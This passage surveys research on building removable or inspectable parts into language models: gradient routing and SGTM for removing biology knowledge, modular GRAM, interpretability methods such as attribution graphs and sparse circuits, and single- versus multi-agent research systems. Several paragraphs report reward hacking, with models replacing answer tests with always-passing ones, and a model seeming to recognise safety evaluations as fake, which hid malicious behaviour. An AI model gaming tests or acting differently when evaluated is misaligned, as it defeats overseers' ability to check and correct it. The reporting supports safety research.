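*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes the method to reduce this damage. The original version blocked the error signal at a layer's outputs, which also altered the signal reaching earlier layers and let the labelled text update some shared weights. For this text, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) computes all the derivatives normally, then sets those for the core weights to zero just before the update. It also switches the region off for text that is confidently labelled as ordinary, as in the repaired toy model. Text with an uncertain label runs through the whole network and can update all its weights.

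The main experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The region consisted of, in each layer, 64 of the 4,096 feedforward units and one of the 32 attention heads. A "weak" filter removed only the biology articles, while a "strict" one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

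The table expresses each result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 per cent means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38 per cent less computation. A successful method has a high penalty for biology and low penalties elsewhere. The last column shows how much biology text it took to bring performance on biology back to an ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Text needed to restore biology |
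|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million tokens |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on other articles. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter. It resisted retraining about seven times as long as RMU. The original form of gradient routing did much worse, and its losses at the end of training were roughly those of the weakly filtered model after 20 per cent of training.

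SGTM might resist retraining only because it produces a slightly worse model, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. In this comparison, SGTM resisted retraining for about as long as the weakly filtered model. Its performance on biology recovered faster at first, which suggests that the method had hidden some of the knowledge only superficially.

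### How wrong labels change the comparison

Shilov and colleagues studied labelling errors by training a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When labels missed 20 per cent of the Spanish text, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second token count to the first, was about 0.7 per cent. For a data filter it would be 100 per cent, because all the Spanish text that the filter misses counts as leakage. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

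Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption inside the trained model. As expected, unlabelled Spanish text changed the region much more than English text did. But the core received updates of nearly the same size from both languages. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, so these results only partly confirm the mechanism.

SGTM helped most when the labels covered 40 to 80 per cent of the Spanish text. With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish just as well and left the model better at English. For most combinations of missed Spanish and wrongly flagged English, SGTM left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did. A developer with very good labels therefore has little reason to choose SGTM over filtering, unless they want to keep a version of the model that has the capability.

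Good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98 per cent of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of the texts it flags are harmless. Filtering with it would discard over 8 per cent of the training data. Spanish is also an easier target than hazardous biology, because many Spanish words never appear in the English stories.

### Larger models with several removable modules

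*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to larger models and more than one target. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each target subject beside every feedforward network. Text on a target subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes the core. Ordinary text always updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it.

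They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. By switching modules on and off, they made this one model behave much like five models trained on separately filtered data, using a fifth of the training computation. They could also switch on several modules together, so the four modules give 16 possible versions of the model, although it had never trained with several on at once. With all four on, it predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone.

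A simpler method matched GRAM in the main test, where the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a separate low-rank adapter for each subject. GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on together and when half of the data had no labels. In the test with missing labels, removing a GRAM module left the model only as good at the target subjects as an ordinary model after 60 per cent of its training. With filtering or adapters, the figure was 85 per cent.

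The results held from 50 million to 5 billion weights. After removal, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and absolute ability matters more for misuse. They ran the two largest sizes only once each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion weights departed from the trend, a departure they attribute to GRAM's settings. Their retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it represents an attacker with limited resources.

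*Memorization Sinks* (2025) tried to confine memorised passages by masking gradients, much as Cloud and colleagues did. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the memorisation units were removed, and removing them harmed its general performance more as training continued. GRAM and SGTM both keep the core from depending too much on the removable part, which may explain why they did better.

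The method can also confine a behaviour. Cloud and colleagues had separated two behaviours in a simple grid game. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models of up to 8 billion weights that were learning to cheat for reward, for instance by replacing the test of their answer with one that always passes. Whenever a monitor detected cheating, training on that attempt updated only a removable set of added units. Deleting those units almost eliminated cheating and kept most of the improvement on the intended task.

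### What engineers gain from a confined capability

These methods weaken Drexler's conclusion because they give engineers a part they can identify and remove, without requiring hand-designed stages or a readable interface. The training is not quite end to end, since the masks stop the final error from adjusting some of the weights. Developers can choose how strictly to apply the masks. When GRAM lets virology text update the core more often, the model learns virology better, but less of that knowledge is in the module.

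Developers also have to choose a capability, such as virology, before pretraining and find examples of it. Absorption makes incomplete labels less of a problem, but it doesn't remove the need to choose in advance. If developers later discover that the model is dangerously good at something else, they have no module to delete. Roland and colleagues tested up to 20 subjects in a model trained on children's stories, and removal became slightly less effective as the number of subjects grew. Drexler's broad system would perform thousands of tasks, and nobody has shown that a model could have a separate module for most of them.

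Subjects also overlap, so removing one can weaken others. The weak filter removed only biology articles from Wikipedia, but the model also became worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing could allow a better trade-off than filtering. A capable model might also work out missing virology from general biology or from documents supplied in a prompt. Roland and colleagues reply that developers can monitor what users supply, and that misuse is at least harder when the model has to rederive a subject.

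A deletion test can also show that a module was necessary for a capability such as virology, but not that it worked well. With SGTM's standard region, the compute penalty for biology was already 85 per cent before Shilov and colleagues deleted it, so the complete model had never learned biology properly. In another version, they enlarged the region to 256 units and let biology text update some shared weights. The penalty was then 30 per cent with the region and 88 per cent without it. The extra space may have helped the model learn biology. *LACUNA* (2026) reports that models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights could reliably memorise personal facts in 5 per cent of their weights, but not in 1 or 2 per cent.

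Even a module that has learned its subject well has to be tested together with the core. In the repaired toy model, the region adds 2 to the output for virology text, which is correct only because the core supplies 1. If later training changes the core's contribution to 1.5, the output will be wrong even if the region stays the same. Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether fine-tuning a model to follow instructions would preserve the separation, and even narrow fine-tuning can have broad side effects. Engineers can measure performance on virology with the module on and off, but they have to repeat the test whenever the module or the core changes.

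## Finding components inside a trained network

Gradient routing gives engineers removable parts only for capabilities that someone chose before pretraining, which leaves out most of what a network learns. To find the parts responsible for other capabilities, engineers can search the network after ordinary training, or they can constrain training so that parts are easier to find, without deciding in advance what each part will do. Both approaches require choosing a kind of unit to look for, and a single neuron, the obvious choice, rarely has just one function.

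### Three features in two numbers

Suppose a network must record whether a text is in French, contains code or is a contract, and has only two neurons for the purpose. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

- French: (1, 0)
- code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- contract: (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers detect a feature by taking the dot product of the neurons' values with the feature's direction and treating negative results as zero. A French novel gives (1, 0), which scores 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, so the network detects only French. French text with code in it gives the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 for French, 0.5 for code and −1 for contract. The network still detects the right features, but more weakly. If all three features are present, the directions cancel and the network detects none of them. This arrangement, called superposition,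 lets a network store more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them occur together.

The second neuron is positive for code and negative for contracts. If an engineer switches it off, both kinds of text give (−0.5, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them. The first neuron looks like a French detector, but switching it off also lowers the scores for code and contracts from 1 to 0.75. To remove French without affecting code or contracts, the engineer would have to work out which features each text contains and subtract the French direction only from French texts.

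Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that neurons in language models typically perform many unrelated functions, partly because of superposition. Their method therefore replaces the neurons with a much larger set of features before looking for components.

### Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which trains a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the model's feedforward networks. Each of the transcoder's features reads the model's internal vector *x* at one layer and has its own weights *w*. The feature's activity is *a* = *w*·*x*, or zero if *w*·*x* falls below a threshold. An active feature adds a vector to the imitated output of that layer's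 feedforward network and of every later one. Training brings these sums closer to the real networks' outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token.

Haiku's transcoder was an imperfect imitation, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feedforward networks with transcoder features. On prompts that the original model had completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, the two models agreed on the most likely next token half the time.

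To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They add back whatever it gets wrong at each layer as an error term, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach that output in the same way.

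When the attention patterns and some scaling factors are held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error term adds −0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 3. An attribution graph shows all these contributions for one prompt. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation.

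One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. These and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, alongside the two-step path through Texas.

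After labelling and grouping the features, the researchers tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced activity in the Texas features but hardly changed the capital features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

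The swap is the strongest evidence, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. The suppression tests are harder to interpret because the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which is a stronger intervention than switching them off. The tests show that the features can control the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on them.

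### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one graph, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The rest came from error terms, which have no explanation. For a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

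Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the model attended to it. For some prompts, this makes the graph useless. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding these to the graphs. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have also replicated and extended the method.

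Identifying a function in this way does not make it separable. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's addition features also operate in very different texts that happen to require addition, so removing them would probably damage more than arithmetic.

### A shared store of unspoken words

In the Dallas example, "Texas" is an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, looks for such results across many tasks. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the internal vector *h* would affect the final layer's vector at the same token or later ones. They average this over tokens and a thousand prompts:

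*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer).

The method multiplies an internal vector by *J* and passes the result through the model's output layer. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the readout included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

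Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that combine a few of them. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

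This is evidence for an interface nobody designed, whose contents people can partly read. The interface serves many subjects at once and doesn't follow the divisions Drexler expected. The readout covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

The readout can also improve tests of the whole model. During some safety evaluations, the readout contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as a test. Removing the representations associated with these words sometimes revealed malicious behaviour that the ordinary evaluation had missed.

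### Training a network with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make functions easier to find by changing how the network trains. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one concept across many places or combine many concepts.

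The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could achieve a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 per cent. A training procedure learned which nodes (neurons and similar small units) to keep and froze the others at their average values over the training data.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

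1. In the first feedforward network, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark and a negative value with a single one.

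The circuit was sufficient for the task, because the model still performed it with every other node frozen. It was also necessary, because performance fell sharply when the team disabled only the circuit. Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model (one without this limit on its weights) with the same pretraining loss.

However, the circuit's parts aren't fully separate from the rest of the model. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. The team also found that only some nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data. An engineer who removed the circuit would have to check what else its nodes do.

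*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but processors are much faster at multiplying full blocks of numbers than at picking out scattered ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also struggled to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

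They suggest instead using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal vectors. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

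### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition looks for components in a network's weights after ordinary training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that transcoders describe a network using functions that differ in form from the network's own, which makes it hard to know which weights to edit or how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

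One method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. A second network learns which pieces the model needs for each token. Training favours pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each token. It should also be possible to switch off any combination of the unneeded pieces, fully or partly, without changing the output.

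Allowing any combination of pieces to be switched off prevents pieces that cancel each other out from being mistaken for irrelevant ones. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Switching off both changes nothing, but switching off either one alone changes the output, so both count as needed under the stricter rule. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the researchers test random ones and also search for those that do the most damage.

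When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the method produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. Pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several attention heads, which suggests that whole heads, like single neurons, are poor units of function.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the point in the original training run when the model had the same loss.

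| What remains switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The model works worse with only the needed pieces than with random fractions of the others added, so the supposedly unneeded pieces must still do something useful. The decomposition also fails when a search looks for harmful combinations of pieces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, because with thousands of pieces, the worst combination may add up many tiny effects that would never coincide in normal use.

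### Components for web pages and for two lines of Python

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one undivided remainder. They applied this method to the parts of Bushnaq and colleagues' model used to process CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 pieces, using about 7 per cent of the computation the full decomposition had needed.

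They then ran a model made only of those pieces. Its divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested. Given English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly. The pieces therefore work as a small, imperfect CSS model.

Removing CSS from the full model is harder because many of the 1,638 pieces also help with other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked out some that were active almost only on CSS, such as one for indentation. Removing these individually made the model worse at CSS without affecting its performance on other languages, but the model kept some of its CSS ability. Deleting one of EMO's groups of experts might also leave the model with much of its ability in that group's subject.

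Python programmers usually begin files with lines such as "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 pieces that help produce "np" and "pd", including some that help with only one of the two. Removing these specialized pieces stopped the model from producing either ending and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged.

They also swapped the outputs of two pairs of pieces without changing the inputs the pieces responded to. The edited model wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", including in ordinary programs. The decomposition had not been optimised for swaps, and these were the only two pairs they tried, so this is strong evidence that they had found where the model stores the endings. But Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case, and facts that a model uses in many contexts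 will probably take more work.

### From identification to a component test

To test a component, engineers need a specification, a way to run it on its own, and a range of inputs over which the result holds. The table shows how far four of these experiments meet those conditions.

| Part | Specification | Running it alone | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas-to-Austin features | Name the capital of the state that contains the city | No, because the graph relies on error terms and attention patterns from the full model | One prompt and a few swaps |
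| Haiku's addition features | Respond to particular numbers, digits or sums | No, because each feature reads the model's internal vectors | All 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Quotation-mark circuit | Close a string with the mark that opened it | Partly, with the rest of the network frozen at average values | Examples of one task |
| CSS pieces | Give the same predictions as the original model | Yes | A broad sample of CSS |

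The CSS pieces come closest to a part that engineers could test on its own, but the test compares them with the original model. If that model writes faulty CSS, a faithful copy of its CSS component will make the same mistakes and still pass. Engineers could instead test the CSS model against the rules of the language, but they would then have a smaller model whose workings they didn't understand, unless they also knew what its 1,638 pieces do.

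The quotation-mark circuit has a proper specification because anyone can say which mark is correct. Its individual nodes could have specifications too. For example, the activation of the neuron for the type of mark should be positive for double marks, negative for single marks and near zero for everything else. Engineers could check this on millions of lines of code without running the rest of the circuit.

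Such a specification is hard to write from examples. One of Haiku's addition features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, but Ameisen and colleagues, working from examples, first thought it responded to any sum ending in 5. A sum such as 7 + 8, which ends in 5 but has no 6 or 9, can test which description is right, and in arithmetic they could check every case. They point out that this kind of mistake must be much harder to avoid with features for refusing requests, where nobody can list all the inputs.

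### Explanations that fail on other inputs

The corrected replacement model behind an attribution graph matches the original exactly on one prompt, but it can behave differently when anything changes. Ameisen and colleagues measured this by making the same internal change in both models. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with each layer. A graph may therefore describe a feature's immediate effects reliably but a long chain of effects poorly.

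Freezing neurons at their average values may also make the explanations in Gao and colleagues' tests look more robust than they are. Suppose an explanation treats a neuron as irrelevant, and the neuron's value varies between −2 and 2 with an average of zero. Freezing it at zero prevents it from interfering with the circuit. At 2, it might disrupt the circuit, or the full model might have to cancel out its effect.

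Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that would detect this. It requires the circuit to keep working when supposedly irrelevant nodes take any value they had during training, and when values that the explanation treats as equivalent are swapped. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass. In early experiments, the requirement for irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than the simpler test, which freezes those nodes at their averages, and the circuits for only some tasks met the requirement for swapped values. The researchers argue that the simpler test is unlikely to overstate how well a circuit works, because unnatural average values should usually make it perform worse, and that disabling the circuit provides a separate check.

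The bracket-counting circuit is a better answer to the critics. It determines whether a Python list is closed with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens. If the signal is 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for other tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2 and a simple list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit should wrongly close it with a single bracket.

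The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list also made the sparse model close the list with two brackets. The explanation therefore predicted failures on inputs outside the task used to find the circuit. Even when engineers can't test a part alone, they could use an explanation of it to work out where it should fail, then run the whole model on those inputs.

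### Different explanations that fit equally well

Several explanations can also fit the same behaviour. If a network has two mechanisms for closing quotations, and either is enough, a search for the smallest circuit will return only one. That circuit would pass a sufficiency test but fail a necessity test, because the other mechanism would still close the quotation if the circuit were removed. Similarly, the car's emergency braking hid the planner's failure until CW-Net revealed it. The quotation-mark circuit passed both tests, but Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that parameter decomposition can miss redundant mechanisms, since a fraction of them may be enough to reproduce the output.

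The choice of tool can also change the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced how it produced the answer, using two kinds of transcoder. When each transcoder feature could affect only its own layer, the resulting graph contained a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. When features could also affect later layers, the chain disappeared. The simpler graph is easier to read, but if the chain exists in the model, it misrepresents how the model reaches its answer. Changing one answer to another, as in the Sacramento test, would not show how many steps the model takes to reach it.

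A more direct check is to repeat a decomposition from a different random starting point. For the full decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues' model, the best-matching pieces from two runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Some of this mismatch may be harmless, since two sets of pieces can describe the same calculation in different ways. But an engineer who wrote a specification for one run's pieces could not assume the next run would find them.

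Targeted decompositions agreed much better across runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran theirs twice on the "np" and "pd" lines and found strong matches, especially in the inputs that each piece responds to. They also decomposed the two lines separately, and 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint run had a close match in at least one of the separate runs. This is encouraging for narrow functions, but the tests covered only two lines of code in a four-layer model.

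Lindsey and colleagues present their graphs as hypotheses and their case studies only as proof that certain mechanisms exist. They warn that their method would very likely miss some computations that matter for safety. Failing to find a dangerous mechanism with it would therefore be only weak evidence that a model has none.

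## Research agents: separate roles or one model trained on the whole task

Engineers who look for components inside a trained network must interpret its internal vectors. In a system built from several calls to a language model, some components are outside the network and exchange ordinary text. Research agents answer hard questions by searching the web and writing a report. Some are role-based, meaning developers instruct one call to plan, others to search, and another to check or write. Others are trained end to end, so that one model learns to plan, search and answer through reinforcement learning on the final result.

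### A question about wood stoves

Suppose a town council asks whether towns that banned wood-burning stoves had fewer hospital admissions for asthma afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how a role-based agent would handle this. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because its context window (the text a model can take in at once) is cut short if it exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, each with its own instructions and context window. One might list the bans and their dates, another might look for air measurements, and a third might look for hospital figures. The lead agent combines their findings, starts more subagents if something is missing, and writes the report. A citation agent then finds the passages in the sources that support each claim.

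Suppose the third subagent misreads a news article and reports that asthma admissions fell by 18 per cent, when soot fell by 18 per cent and admissions by 8. The wrong figure is in a message that engineers can read, and they can test each handover for such errors.

| Handover | What it contains | What engineers can test |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent to subagents | Assignments | Whether they cover the question without overlapping |
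| Subagents to lead agent | Findings and their sources | Whether each finding matches its source, and whether the subagent found studies known to exist |
| Lead agent to citation agent | Draft report | Whether it keeps the figures and doubts in the findings |
| Citation agent to user | Report with citations | Whether each cited passage supports the claim |

An end-to-end agent does the whole task with one model, without such handovers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a model that writes its thoughts at each step and then either uses a tool or stops. It has three tools, for searching, reading web pages and running code. On average it takes 23 steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. Given the council's question, it would run a search, open the article, note the 18 per cent figure and perhaps look for the original study.

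Engineers can record all of these steps and test the tools separately. They can also correct the article and let the model continue from there. But they have no separate plan to test. A search for "stove ban asthma study" might follow from a plan made ten steps earlier or be a reaction to the last page, and in either case nobody can say what the correct search would have been.

Even this agent has a component that its developers designed, a context manager that keeps important information and discards documents the model no longer needs. Moonshot AI says that a simple agent could fill its context window within 10 steps without the context manager, but that a run can last more than 50 steps with it. Engineers could test the context manager on recorded documents, for example by checking whether it keeps the page that gives the 8 per cent figure.

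### The case for training on the result

Moonshot AI objects to role-based workflows because they depend on particular versions of language models. When the models or tools change, engineers have to revise the instructions by hand. An end-to-end agent learns planning and tool use together, without a prewritten workflow. Moonshot AI cites OpenAI's Deep Research as an earlier success of this approach.

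Training rewards correct answers and favours reaching them in fewer steps. If a run of *T* steps ends with a correct answer worth *r*, step *i* receives *r* · *γ*^(*T* − *i*), where *γ* is between 0 and 1. With *r* = 1 and *γ* = 0.95, the first step receives 0.63 if the run takes 10 steps and 0.38 if it takes 20. Every step in a successful run receives some reward, including mistakes that didn't change the answer. If the council had asked only whether admissions fell, a step that confused 18 per cent with 8 would still have earned a reward.

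On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the model's score rose from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent, almost entirely through this training. This is good evidence that a model can learn to search from a single final reward, but it doesn't show that the method beats separate roles, because Moonshot AI deliberately excluded workflows that combine several leading models from its comparison. The training also needed questions with reliable answers. A report for a council has no single correct text, so training on whole reports would need a grader whose judgement developers trust.

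### What Anthropic gained from a team

On Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2 per cent. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 40 to 76, and Anthropic doesn't give the actual scores. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

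The two systems probably did not use equal computation. Anthropic does not say that they did, and its single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, while its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. They may still be the practical way to use that many tokens, since subagents can search at the same time and no single context window has to hold everything. Working in parallel cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex questions.

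Separate parts also helped the engineers improve the system. They built an agent that tested a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time. But the roles were less independent than the tools. Small changes to the lead agent could change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, so testing only the part that changed would not have been enough. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025, although each might have passed a test of its own searching.

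The right output for each role is also hard to specify, because one run may need three sources and another ten to reach the same answer. Anthropic therefore mostly grades the final result. It tried several language-model judges for different aspects of the output, but a single judge applying one list of criteria gave more consistent grades that better matched people's.

### Which tasks gain from several agents

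*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and test. The table gives average success rates in per cent for the single agent and two of the teams. In one team, a coordinator directs the workers and checks their results. In the other, the workers never communicate, and the system just joins their outputs.

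| Task | One agent | Coordinated team | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |

Financial analysis gained most from using a team of agents because they could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately before the coordinator combined their findings. Planning in Minecraft lost most because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

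Web research, the closest of these tasks to the council's question, gained little. The best design, a debate between agents, raised the success rate from 31.8 to 34.7 per cent. Anthropic's much larger gain probably depends on how many of its questions split into separate parts as easily as the one about board members. The council's question splits fairly well at first, but someone still has to match each ban with hospital figures for the same town and years.

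Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because it comes from a statistical model that explained 37 per cent of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it. The tests of software and command-line work used only 20 problems for each combination.

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed between 1.1 and 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The coordinator still seems to be a useful place for a check, since independent workers did worse than the coordinated team on five of the six tasks.

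Kim and colleagues tried to match computation by giving every design the same maximum total number of steps, but the designs still used different amounts. Independent workers used 58 per cent more computation than the single agent, coordinated teams 285 per cent more, and the most elaborate design 515 per cent more. The results in which teams did worse than the single agent are therefore more convincing than those in which they did better, because the teams did worse despite using more computation.

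### Giving the single agent the same budget

A fair comparison has to decide what the single agent may do with the computation that a team spends on talking. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers one model could write for the cost of a debate. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, in which each agent rereads the question and the others' latest answers, the number is

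*KT* + (*T* − 1) · *K*(*K* − 1) · *r*,

where *r* is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the question and the answer. If five agents debate for two rounds and the answers are as long as the questions, *r* is 0.5 and the debate costs as much as 20 separate answers. Comparing it with one answer mixes up the benefit of debating with the benefit of trying 20 times.

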